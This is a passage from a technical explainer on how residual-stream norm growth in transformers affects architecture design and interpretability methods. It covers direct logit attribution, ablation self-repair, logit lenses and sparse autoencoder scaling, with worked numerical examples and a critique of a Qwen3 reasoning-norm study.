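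An ordinary pre-norm layer can't adjust its output to each token's norm. To estimate how much this matters, Figliolia and Millidge sorted the residual stream vectors of ordinary models into 32,000 groups by direction and compared the norms within each group. In a 22-layer model, the tenth-percentile norm was on average 0.75 times the group's mean, and the ninetieth was 1.26 times. A perpendicular output 0.3 times as long as the mean norm would turn a vector at the tenth percentile by 22 degrees and one at the ninetieth by 13.

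They then trained five pairs of mixture-of-experts models on 50 billion tokens each. Every model has about 900 million parameters and uses 150 million per token, so the deeper models are narrower. The table gives their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Layers | Width | Ordinary model | Norm-agnostic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
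| 22 | 1,280 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 1,120 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 1,024 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 928 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The norm-agnostic models had a lower training loss at every depth, and their advantage was largest in the deepest models. Their advantage on HellaSwag also grew with depth, though unevenly, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

In the 18-layer norm-agnostic model, the residual stream's norm was about 120 times lower than in its ordinary counterpart. Figliolia and Millidge also added up the turning angles over all layers. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the norm-agnostic models but more slowly in the ordinary ones. Within each norm-agnostic model, the average αm was nearly the same at all depths, even though α started out smaller in later layers.

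We would expect this if norm growth limits late layers, but the design itself causes part of the turning. Even a sublayer with little to add turns the stream unless m is small, because the network stretches the perpendicular part of the sublayer's output to a fixed length. The lower loss is better evidence, but removing the parallel parts, fixing the length, making m depend on the input or adding a new output stage could each have caused it.

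Some of the turning also seems unnecessary. Because αm is available before the sublayer runs, the network can skip a sublayer that would hardly turn the stream. Models that skipped about 20 to 25 percent of sublayer computations and used the saved compute to train on more tokens matched the full-depth baseline.

### Choosing among earlier writes

The designs so far keep a running sum, in which a sublayer can't read one earlier write without all the others. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI replaced the sum with a weighted average. If v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ is what sublayer i writes, the input to sublayer l is

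hₗ = cₗ₀v₀ + cₗ₁v₁ + … + cₗ,ₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

The weights come from a softmax over the scores wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ), where wₗ is a learned vector for the sublayer. They are positive and add up to 1, so the input's norm can't exceed the largest norm among the writes. The weights also differ between tokens because the writes do.

This rule addresses the fading of early writes more directly than the norm-agnostic network does. After 48 equal, perpendicular writes, each write is 14 percent as long as the ordinary stream. If the rule gives one write a weight of one half and splits the rest equally among the others, that weighted write is 99 percent as long as the sublayer's input.

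According to Sebastian Raschka's explainer, also titled *Attention Residuals*, all the vectors wₗ start at zero, so every earlier output initially has the same weight. An equal-weight average is the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms, and the next normalization removes that division. At the start of training, the model therefore computes the same function as a pre-norm model with the same weights, although its layer inputs have much smaller norms before normalization. Any improvement must come from the unequal weights the model learns, rather than from the bound on the norm alone.

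Storing every write takes a lot of memory in large models. The Kimi Team's lower-memory version groups the sublayers into about eight blocks, adds up the writes within each block as usual, and applies the weighted average to the embedding and the block sums. In their scaling experiments, this version matched the loss of ordinary models that used 1.25 times as much compute. They also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion in use per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than its ordinary counterpart on all the benchmarks tested, and the length of its sublayer outputs stayed bounded across depth.

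That last result is relevant to why the norm grows. The Kimi Team share the view that late layers of ordinary models write longer vectors because shorter ones would have too little effect relative to what is already in the stream. If so, late layers should stop doing this once the model can reduce the weight of old content in another way, and this is roughly what happened. But the new model also had more even gradients across layers, which could by themselves have made the output norms more equal.

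Hyper-connections also change the residual sum. They keep several parallel streams, which the model learns to mix. A later version constrains the mixing so that it preserves the size of the signal. In both versions, a sublayer's input is a learned mixture of several vectors, so an interpreter has no single vector to treat as the residual stream.

### Letting the stream grow more

Srivastava and Kanan took the opposite course with LayerRoPE, their design with separate factors for each sublayer's input and output:

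x ← x + bₗ ⊙ Sublayer(aₗ ⊙ x/RMS(x))

The vectors aₗ and bₗ replace each layer's separate gains. The model builds them from gain vectors shared by all layers, which it multiplies by a power of the layer number, lᵝ, and rotates by an angle that depends on depth. The exponents β start at −0.5, which gives the same damping as LayerNorm Scaling. At 1.3 billion parameters, training made the exponents for outputs positive, and the multiplier on those outputs ended up 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

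To test the design at great depth, Srivastava and Kanan trained models with 48 to 512 layers and a width of only 128 on up to 2.6 billion tokens. LayerRoPE's loss fell almost steadily up to 512 layers and was the lowest at every depth. Ordinary pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling and output-side normalization (the Gemma 2 design) both became worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each.

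Ordinary pre-norm kept improving for longer than the two designs that limit norm growth. If norm growth were the main obstacle to depth, pre-norm should have failed first. The test is extreme, however, because few practical models are so narrow for their depth. Srivastava and Kanan also trained these models without weight decay, which removes one reason late layers might be unable to write longer vectors.

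In models with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, the designs that limit norm growth scored higher than pre-norm. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 48.0 percent for pre-norm, 50.9 percent for LayerNorm Scaling, 51.6 percent for output-side normalization and 52.6 percent for LayerRoPE. Output-side normalization doesn't keep the vectors that layers add to the residual stream equally long, since its output gains rose to about three times their first-layer value.

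An even larger norm did no visible harm in a looped model, which applies the same group of layers several times. Adding LayerRoPE raised the norm of the vector passed between loops from about a thousand to about a billion, while perplexity fell from 12.49 to 12.09.

Srivastava and Kanan conclude that widening the stream works better than damping it, but their ablation suggests that size is only part of the explanation. In a model with 134 million parameters and output-side normalization, the full LayerRoPE design lowered the loss by 0.047. The depth-dependent rotation alone lowered it by 0.019, or 40 percent as much, although rotating a gain vector doesn't change its length. LayerRoPE also shares gains between layers and tolerates higher learning rates, so comparing it with LayerNorm Scaling doesn't isolate the effect of the stream's norm.

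The reported norms are also hard to interpret, because a final norm 120 times lower or a variance 4 times higher compares only absolute magnitudes. Each layer's relative update size, its turning angle, and the effect of skipping it would be more informative.

A cleaner experiment would keep the pre-norm design and multiply the writes of layer l by a fixed lᵝ, with a different β in each model. The learned weights could partly cancel this scaling, so experimenters would have to check that relative update sizes differ between the models. If norm growth causes weak late layers, skipping a late layer should do more damage in models where the stream grows less, as long as their late writes are larger relative to the stream. Even then, the result would show the benefit of larger relative updates, which a model can also have while its norm grows.

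### Reading the redesigned models

The usual tools need adjustment for each of these designs. In a model with LayerNorm Scaling, the learned gains rise steeply with depth, but much of that rise only cancels the fixed scaling factor, so one should multiply the two before comparing layers. In LayerRoPE and in models with output-side normalization, the model rescales the output of each attention or MLP sublayer before adding it to the residual stream. Recording the output before this rescaling gives the wrong relative update size.

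Output-side normalization also makes what one attention head writes to the residual stream depend on the other heads, because the heads' outputs are added together and their sum is then divided by a scale that depends on all of them. The norm-agnostic network adds a further dependence by removing the part of the combined output that is parallel to the residual stream.

With attention residuals, norm growth no longer determines how much of an early write remains. One sublayer can give the write almost no weight and the next can give it most of the weight, so its share can fall and then rise again. Researchers interpreting the model therefore have to record each token's depth weights as well as the writes. Using a logit lens at an intermediate layer also requires choosing which weights to apply, because no single running sum exists there. The block version keeps ordinary addition within each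 block. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight sublayers, or four transformer layers.

Attention concentrated on the first token in the ordinary model but not in the 22-layer norm-agnostic model. Figliolia and Millidge suggest that heads no longer need an attention sink, because a small m can directly suppress an attention sublayer's output. A rule such as always excluding the first token may therefore not apply to such models.

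The length of the stream, ρ, also affects how confident the norm-agnostic network's predictions are, whereas the final normalization in an ordinary pre-norm model discards the length. The norm-agnostic network compares the stream's final direction with each token's vector and multiplies the similarities by ρ. If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the leading token has 88 percent of their combined probability. Doubling ρ raises the difference to 4 and the leading token's share to 98 percent, without changing the order of the tokens. Every turn of the stream increases ρ, so if two streams start at the same length, the one that the layers turn further ends with a more confident prediction.

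## Tracing a prediction back to layers and heads

In an ordinary pre-norm model, the final normalization divides every write in the stream by the same number. Direct logit attribution uses this to split a token's logit into one contribution per write. Let w₀ be the embedding and w₁ to wₙ the writes of all the sublayers. If σ is the final normalization scale, γ and β are the gain and bias of that normalization, and u is the token's row of the output matrix, then

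logit = u·(γ ⊙ w₀)/σ + u·(γ ⊙ w₁)/σ + … + u·(γ ⊙ wₙ)/σ + u·β

In a LayerNorm model, one first subtracts the mean from each write. The contributions and the bias term add up exactly to the logit because every contribution uses the normalization scale of the actual final residual stream. An attention sublayer's contribution can be split further by head, and an MLP's by neuron.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single raw logit means little. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, remove the constant by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Taking the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens also removes it.

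### Why late writes lead the ranking

With a fixed scale, a write's contribution to a token's logit depends only on its length and its alignment with the token's output direction. In GPT-2 XL, layer 41's write is about 4.9 times as long as layer 5's, so at the same alignment it would contribute about 4.9 times as much.

As with the norms of head outputs, this comparison is correct for the final stream but leaves out indirect effects. In induction, an early head records at each position which token came before it. That head may contribute nothing directly to the copied token's logit, but the later head needs this information to find the token to copy. A small direct contribution therefore does not show that an early layer is unimportant.

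### What a fixed scale hides

Suppose the final stream is the sum of two writes, (6, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0), so its norm is 10. For simplicity, suppose also that the stream is divided by its norm and a token's logit is the first coordinate of the result. The first write then contributes 0.6 to the logit and the second contributes 0. Removing the second write lowers the norm to 6 and raises the logit to 1.0, although the first write is unchanged and no component has compensated for the removal.

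The second write was holding the logit down by lengthening the stream. To include this effect, one has to recompute the scale. Let c be the write's contribution at the fixed scale, S the scale with the write and S′ the scale without it. Leaving the bias aside, removing the write from the final stream lowers the logit by

c − (S/S′ − 1)(logit − c)

The second term depends on everything else in the stream, so it can outweigh a small c. If a head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 10 and removing it shrinks the scale by 1 percent, the other contributions rise from 9.9 to 10.0, so the head's effect with a recomputed scale is almost zero.

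*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The two results differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the recomputed effect, with a confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. The comparison used the logit of the correct token. If those logits contained a large constant shared by all tokens, part of the gap would not affect the probabilities, and attributing differences between tokens' logits instead would make the gap smaller.

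A derivative gives yet another answer. With the gain absorbed into u, the derivative of RMSNorm assigns a write w the contribution

(√d/‖x‖) · (u·w − (u·x)(x·w)/‖x‖²)

where x is the final stream. A write that points along the stream receives zero. The writes together make up the stream, so their contributions add up to zero instead of the logit. They describe the effect of slightly strengthening one write, so they can't divide up a prediction. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* starts from this derivative but replaces it with the identity matrix, which is reasonable, up to a common rescaling, for writes nearly perpendicular to the stream.

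### Self-repair through normalization

Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its output and recomputing the later layers. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on unrelated text (a resample ablation). The correct token's logit often falls by less than the component's direct contribution, and researchers call the difference self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

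It looks as if later layers had taken over the missing work, but the scale alone can produce the same result. Rushing and Nanda consider a head with no attention or MLP sublayer after it. Ablating it changes the logit by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution)

where S and S′ are the scales before and after. If the stream gets shorter, S/S′ exceeds 1 and the first term raises the logit. At a ratio of 1.02, a token's lead of 10 logits over another grows by 0.2.

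Ablation usually shortens the stream, since the write was part of it. For example, zeroing a write that is a tenth as long as the final stream and has a cosine of 0.2 with it lowers the norm by 1.5 percent. Late heads tend to write longer vectors, so ablating them tends to change the scale more. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the stream by around 5 percent. For another, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale fell at 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

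Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, in many layers of several models. The figure is rough because they calculated the percentage for each token and set negative values to 0 and values above 100 to 100, which can produce a positive average from pure noise. For example, −100 and 100 average to 0, but after clipping they average to 50. The paper also describes the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The result shows that the effect exists and is probably not small, and Rushing and Nanda advise reading it as directional.

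An ablation also changes the output of other components. Some neurons in the last MLP normally write in the direction opposite to a head's output, and they do so less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10 percent of the contribution of one head in layer 30 in over 40 percent of the cases examined.

Later work separates the two causes more cleanly by freezing the normalization scales. Earlier research had found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the end of a sentence, and backup heads that take over when these are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are ablated. With the scales frozen at their original values, the known backups kept 81 percent of this increase, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth of it. Freezing also made the backups easier to tell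 from other heads, raising a score for this separation from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits repair in GPT-2 XL into two kinds of component response and a normalization term. Ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from remaining components contributing more to the correct answer. Normalization is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in this case.

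The amount of repair measured also depends on the value that replaces the ablated activation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that zero and mean ablation can move the same activation by quite different amounts, sometimes beyond the range the model normally produces. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization.

### Neurons that act through the scale

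Some neurons influence predictions almost entirely by lengthening the final stream. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP that have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. They found that the output matrix of GPT-2 small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, along which a change in the stream barely changes the logits, and that these neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

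Suppose the stream has norm 100 and the leading token is 4 logits ahead of the next, which gives it 98.2 percent of their combined probability. If a neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to the stream, in a direction with no effect on the logits, the norm rises to 125 and every logit shrinks by a fifth. The tokens stay in the same order, but the lead falls to 3.2 logits and the share to 96.1 percent. Direct logit attribution would give the neuron a contribution of zero, even though it made the model less confident.

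A write a tenth as long as the stream would shrink the logits by only 0.5 percent. This may be why the neurons keep such large weights despite weight decay, since they have to lengthen a stream that all the earlier layers have already written to.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss, once with a recomputed scale and once with a fixed one. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six of these confidence-regulating neurons, the loss changed much more with the recomputed scale, and for some of them, most of the change disappeared when the scale was fixed. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B.

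The researchers also examined the neurons when a passage of 100 tokens appears twice. GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the second copy. Capping one neuron at its average activation from the first copy made the model even more confident, reducing the entropy of its predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70 percent. When the researchers forced an induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, this neuron's activation dropped substantially. The head therefore influences the final confidence through the neuron and the scale, and direct logit attribution shows neither step.

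Two later studies looked for wider roles. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models keep most of these neurons, with very similar weights, after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It concludes that the neurons can't explain why the models before and after differ in confidence, but similar weights don't rule out a difference in how strongly the neurons activate. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablated the neurons on prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, and counted how often the model switched from one source to the other. Rescaling all logits can't by itself change which token is most likely, so a switch would have to come from the neurons' small direct effects, the final bias or something else.

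### Writes that later layers erase

Attribution can also give a component too much credit. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model whose output later heads remove. They measured how much of the head's output w remains in the stream x with the ratio x·w/‖w‖². The ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of that sublayer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to w and together removed about 91 percent of it. When the researchers excluded w from the input to these heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to w itself.

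Direct logit attribution counts the early head (the writer) and the erasers as separate contributors with opposite signs. Across 30 text samples, their contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers cancelled an average of 61 percent of the writer's apparent contribution. Someone who looked only at the writer would greatly overestimate its effect.

Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts for which attribution gives the early head a large role. For example, the model predicts "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", and the head seems to contribute to that prediction. But the head's contribution stayed the same when they gave it unrelated text, so it was not using the prompt. This test alone doesn't prove that the contribution was illusory, because a head could promote "State" regardless of context. The head's net effect is small because of the erasure.

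The study covers one head in a very small model. Partial cancellation also occurs in larger models, where adjacent layers often write in opposing directions, so attributions for single layers probably overstate some effects there too. This problem does not apply to a write that has only become smaller relative to the growing residual stream, because its direct contribution is real.

### Models trained to run without LayerNorm

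Attribution would be simpler if the normalization scale were constant. Baroni and colleagues modified GPT-2 models to work this way, replacing the scale of one normalization at a time with its average over tokens and fine-tuning after each replacement. On filtered web text, the resulting models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. One constant per normalization is therefore enough to handle the typical growth of the norm in GPT-2, without computing a scale from each token's stream.

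With a constant final scale, removing a write changes the logit by exactly that write's contribution, so the 49 percent gap disappears by design. However, the explanation is exact only for the modified model, and the researchers warn that its internals are similar but not identical to the original's.

The confidence-regulating neurons lost their function. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one. The modified model was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues think the change in these neurons only partly explains this.

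GPT-2 XL is a more extreme case. On unfiltered text, the modified model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, while the median hardly changed. A few texts with unfamiliar tokens caused the higher average. Normalization limits the length of the vector that the output matrix receives, which also limits the logits. With a constant divisor, a residual stream vector with a very large norm can produce extremely large logits, and if the prediction is wrong, the loss is enormous.

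Removing LayerNorm also lowered the first token's norm. In GPT-2 medium it had reached about 3,600, but in the modified model it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. Training included a penalty on differences between tokens' scales, but the researchers saw the same change in experiments without the penalty.

They also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Removing LayerNorm didn't make it more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause most of its errors.

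### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution starts from the finished stream, whereas the logit lens reads an unfinished one:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(hₗ))

Here W_U is the output matrix and Norm is the model's final normalization. Norm computes its scale from the residual stream at layer l, so the lens doesn't show norm growth.

The same write therefore changes the lens's output less at a later layer. The table assumes a stream of width 1,600, a gain of 1 and a final norm of 500. It also assumes that each write is perpendicular to the stream it enters and points along the difference between two tokens' output vectors, and that this difference has length 1.

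| Length of write | Stream norm before it | Shift in the lens | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 7.8 logits | 0.8 logits |
| 10 | 490 | 0.8 logits | 0.8 logits |
| 100 | 490 | 8.0 logits | 8.0 logits |

The early write of length 10 changes the lens output almost as much as the late write of length 100, but its direct contribution to the final logits is only a tenth as large. This is because the lens scales each write relative to the stream at that depth, while attribution scales both writes relative to the final stream.

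A change in the lens output between two layers also mixes new content with the rescaling of old content. If one token leads another by 10 logits and the norm then grows by 4.5 percent through a write that contributes equally to both logits, the lead falls to 9.6 because of rescaling alone. Computing the old stream's logits at the new scale separates the two effects.

The output matrix may not be able to decode an intermediate stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that this would require a linear relation between the middle layers and the last one, which the architecture does not provide. Massive activations are also a practical problem, because the lens is applied before late layers have removed them, and normalization then shrinks everything else. When lens predictions approach the final output only from about the middle of the model, as in Llama 3.1 70B, earlier layers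 may still hold relevant information that the output matrix doesn't decode.

### What learned lenses correct

A learned lens adds a translation step. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write the general form as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(Lh + b))

Each layer has its own matrix L and vector b, trained so that the lens matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The logit lens is the case where L is the identity matrix and b is zero. The OmniLens method restricts L to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, which at width 4,096 and rank 64 needs about 3 percent as many parameters as a full matrix. This restriction made it possible to train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B.

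The translation can correct for features that point in different directions at different depths. It can also shrink components that later layers usually remove, and b can supply a constant that later layers usually add. But the translation can't restore the stream's length, because Norm still comes after it. If a token's stream is 100 times as long as usual, b has a hundredth of its usual relative weight, so a lens fitted to ordinary tokens may work poorly on that token.

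OmniLens also reads the output of each attention and MLP sublayer on its own, so the final normalization rescales that output directly. If b is small, outputs of length 1 and length 100 in the same direction give nearly the same result, so the lens shows which tokens an output promotes but not how much it contributes.

Early layers remain the hardest to read. In GPT-2 small, even lenses with a full matrix matched the final prediction least well at these layers. A good match doesn't show that a layer has reached the final prediction, because the lens is trained to predict that output either way. Pettyjohn and colleagues contrast such trained lenses with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes at a layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses a learned lens to reduce the bias against early heads in its direct scores.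 The lens credits an early head with what later layers typically do to its output, but only as far as a linear map can capture it.

Lenses show what one can decode from an activation but don't show what it causes. Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for signs of toxic language at six kinds of location in an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to reduce toxicity by intervening at each. MLP outputs showed the weakest signs, but changing them reduced toxicity the most. Changing MLP inputs, which showed strong signs, increased toxicity. The rank correlation between the strength of the signs and the reduction in toxicity was −0.43. With only six locations, this is weak evidence of a negative relation, but it does show that a strong signal in the lens did not guarantee a large reduction.

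### A procedure for attribution across depths

1. Choose two candidate tokens and attribute the difference between their logits.
2. Record every write and the final normalization scale. Compute the contributions at that fixed scale and check that, with the bias term, they add up to the actual difference.
3. Remove each write from the final stream and recompute the scale. A large gap between this result and the fixed-scale contribution means that the write acts partly through the stream's length.
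4. For each write with a large contribution, check whether later writes point against it. If they cancel much of it, report the writer and the erasers together.
5. Replace the component's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. Include early components whose direct contribution is close to zero.
6. Repeat the replacement with all normalization scales frozen, to separate rescaling from responses by other components.
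7. Compare early and late components by their total effects from step 5, and list each one's relative update size beside its direct contribution.

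## Comparing and steering features at different depths

Researchers often measure a feature's strength as the length of the residual stream's component along the feature's direction. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's norm grows from about 50 at layer 5 to 187 at layer 35, so a component of length 10 at layer 5 has to grow to about 37 by layer 35 to keep its relative size. If a plot shows a feature becoming almost four times as strong over these layers, it may show only that the norm has grown.

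### Normalizing a feature's strength

Dividing the component by the token's own norm gives the cosine between the stream and the feature's direction. Apart from the gain and a constant factor, this is the feature's size in the next sublayer's input. However, the cosine also changes when other content changes the stream's norm. If unrelated content raises the norm from 100 to 125, the cosine for a feature with a component of 10 falls from 0.10 to 0.08, even though no layer has changed that component. At tokens with massive activations, the cosines for nearly all other features are close to zero.

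Dividing every token's stream by the layer's average norm keeps the differences in norm between tokens, but the result no longer matches the normalized input a sublayer receives. If one token's stream is twice as long as average, its features look twice as strong as they are in that input. The average also has to exclude extreme tokens or be replaced by the median.

A third option is to divide a feature's value by its standard deviation over many tokens, which measures how unusual the value is for that feature. This removes the effect of norm growth, but it can also remove real changes. If a layer doubles one feature at every token and leaves everything else alone, the standard deviation doubles too, so the normalized value stays the same. The result also depends on the text used to compute the standard deviation. A feature for French hardly varies in purely English text, so a single French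 word can get a very large normalized value.

Dividing a feature's magnitude by the token's residual stream norm is the best way to study what later layers can use. To measure how strongly a particular sublayer receives the feature, one should also apply that sublayer's gain to the normalized stream first, since gains rise with depth in many models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a decoder vector, and the autoencoder adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. A common training loss is

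‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, and f₁ to fₘ the feature values, which are never negative. The penalty weight λ sets how strongly training discourages active features.

If the stream is 4.4 times as long at a late layer as at an early one, which is the total growth that Dhor and Chen report for Qwen3-8B-Base, the same fractional error gives a squared error 4.4² ≈ 19 times as large. The feature values and their penalty are only 4.4 times as large, so with the same λ at both layers, sparsity counts for 4.4 times less at the late layer. The late autoencoder will tend to use more features per token and reconstruct the stream more accurately, which someone could mistake for a richer representation. Multiplying λ by 4.4 at the late layer corrects for this. Some autoencoders penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.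 That number doesn't grow with the norm, so λ has to be 19 times as large.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that raw activation norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between recording sites within a layer. For each set of activations, it therefore divides every vector by one fixed number, chosen so that the mean squared norm is 1. After this rescaling, training settings such as the penalty weight transfer more reliably from one autoencoder to another.

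The developers also leave out the special tokens that begin and end a text. This matters because the mean squared norm is sensitive to outliers. If one token in a thousand had a norm 100 times that of the others, it would make the mean squared norm 11 times as large, and dividing by its square root would leave ordinary tokens with a norm of about 0.3 instead of 1.

Feature values from different collections may be in different units. *Gemma Scope* mentions other researchers who scale activations to a mean norm of √d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, where d is 2,304, their feature values would be about 48 times as large as those in *Gemma Scope* for the same content.

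The released dictionaries take raw activations rather than rescaled ones. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the *Gemma Scope* developers made this possible by building the scaling constant back into the weights before release. Training the dictionaries further in that study meant undoing this step without knowing the constant.

The constant can be built into the autoencoder in two ways, which give feature values different meanings. Multiplying the autoencoder's biases and thresholds by the constant puts the feature values in raw units, so they grow with the norm. Dividing the encoder's weights by the constant and multiplying the decoder's output by it keeps the values in rescaled units. In both cases, the same calculation works, which is to multiply each feature value by the length of its decoder vector and divide by the layer's average norm.

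### Dictionaries for several layers

Training one dictionary on several layers makes the imbalance worse because the layers' errors are added into one loss. In the example with a 4.4-fold difference, the late layer accounts for 95 percent of the squared error when both layers have the same fractional error. Reducing the late layer's error from 10 to 9 percent of the norm would lower the loss more than three times as much as reconstructing the early layer perfectly. Training would therefore devote most of the dictionary to late layers.

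*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains a single dictionary on streams from many depths. It applies LayerNorm without gain and bias to each stream vector, so every vector has norm √d, whatever its layer. The autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so it has no penalty weight to adjust. The loss divides each squared error by the squared norm of the rescaled vector. Because that norm is the same for all vectors, the division only multiplies the loss by a constant, and LayerNorm alone makes the layers comparable.

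Standardizing each token removes more information than dividing all of a layer's activations by one number. The dictionary can't represent a token's norm, and it receives nearly identical inputs for all tokens with massive activations. *ScopeSAE* stores the mean and standard deviation of each vector so that it can convert reconstructions back to the original scale.

Crosscoders reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features, so the imbalance in norm between layers is present in every training example. Dividing each layer's activations by a constant for that layer would remove it. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer, and comparing the lengths of these vectors is a natural way to find the layer where the feature is strongest. Without this scaling, the comparison is biased towards late layers, because a feature that always makes up 5 percent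 of the residual stream needs a longer decoder vector where the stream's norm is larger.

In cross-layer transcoders, a related design, each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Normalization here should equalize the lengths of the MLP outputs, which may not grow at the same rate as the stream.

### A test case: norm and reasoning features in Qwen3

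Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose that the residual stream's norm measures how intensively a model is reasoning. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer of several models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The training text was the models' own responses to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered each question twice, once with explicit step-by-step reasoning and once trying to answer directly. At each layer, they defined the reasoning features as the five whose average value rose most from the direct to the reasoned responses.

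In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the activation of these features stayed fairly low through most layers and rose sharply in about the last quarter. The average norm of the residual stream followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that late layers enter a distinct reasoning state, which can be detected from the norm without an autoencoder.

Whether norm growth alone could produce this match depends on how the feature values were normalized. For example, a feature might make up 5 percent of the stream in reasoned responses and 1 percent in direct ones at every layer, while the norm grows from 50 to 200.

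| | Norm 50 | Norm 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value, reasoned response | 2.5 | 10 |
| Raw value, direct response | 0.5 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 | 8 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 |

The raw value and the difference both grow fourfold, as the norm does, although the feature is no more prominent at the later layer. The ratio doesn't change. One appendix of the paper describes dividing the features' average value in reasoned responses by their average in direct responses at the same layer. If the researchers plotted this ratio, norm growth common to both kinds of response cancels, and the late rise needs another cause. Another appendix describes the normalization less clearly and mentions a scale from 0 to the maximum. If the researchers only rescaled each curve to fit that range, norm growth could account for the whole rise.

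Even a correctly calculated ratio can mislead, because a feature that is almost never active in direct responses has a denominator close to zero. A few such features among the five could raise the score sharply even if they are small in the residual stream.

Across layers, the rank correlation between the norm and the activation of the reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in four models. Two quantities that both rise with depth always have a high rank correlation, whatever causes each rise, so this result doesn't show that norm growth explains the rise in activation. Layer number might have correlated with activation about as strongly. Zhang and colleagues compare the norm with three other statistics, which had much weaker or negative correlations. One of these is the entropy of the softmax over the stream's coordinates. It falls whenever the stream is scaled up, so its negative correlation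 may partly reflect norm growth too.

The paper also proves a theorem that links the norm to the reasoning features. Under assumptions that include nearly perpendicular decoder vectors, the total increase in the reasoning features from direct to reasoned responses is roughly proportional to

√(‖h̄_reasoned‖² − ‖h̄_direct‖²)

where h̄ is the average stream over a response. The theorem compares two kinds of response at one layer, so it says nothing about why the features grow from layer to layer. If a later layer made every vector four times as long, both sides would become four times as large, and the theorem would still hold. It is fully compatible with a rise that comes only from scale.

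Comparisons within a layer provide better evidence, since the typical norm at that depth is the same for reasoned and direct responses. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, tokens in reasoned responses had consistently larger residual stream norms than tokens in direct responses. In checks on the last quarter of layers, the part common to both kinds of response had a norm of about 186, and the part specific to reasoning had a norm of about 117. The two parts were nearly orthogonal, so the average residual stream vector of a reasoned response was about a fifth longer than the common part. This suggests that reasoning text has a larger norm, at least on average.

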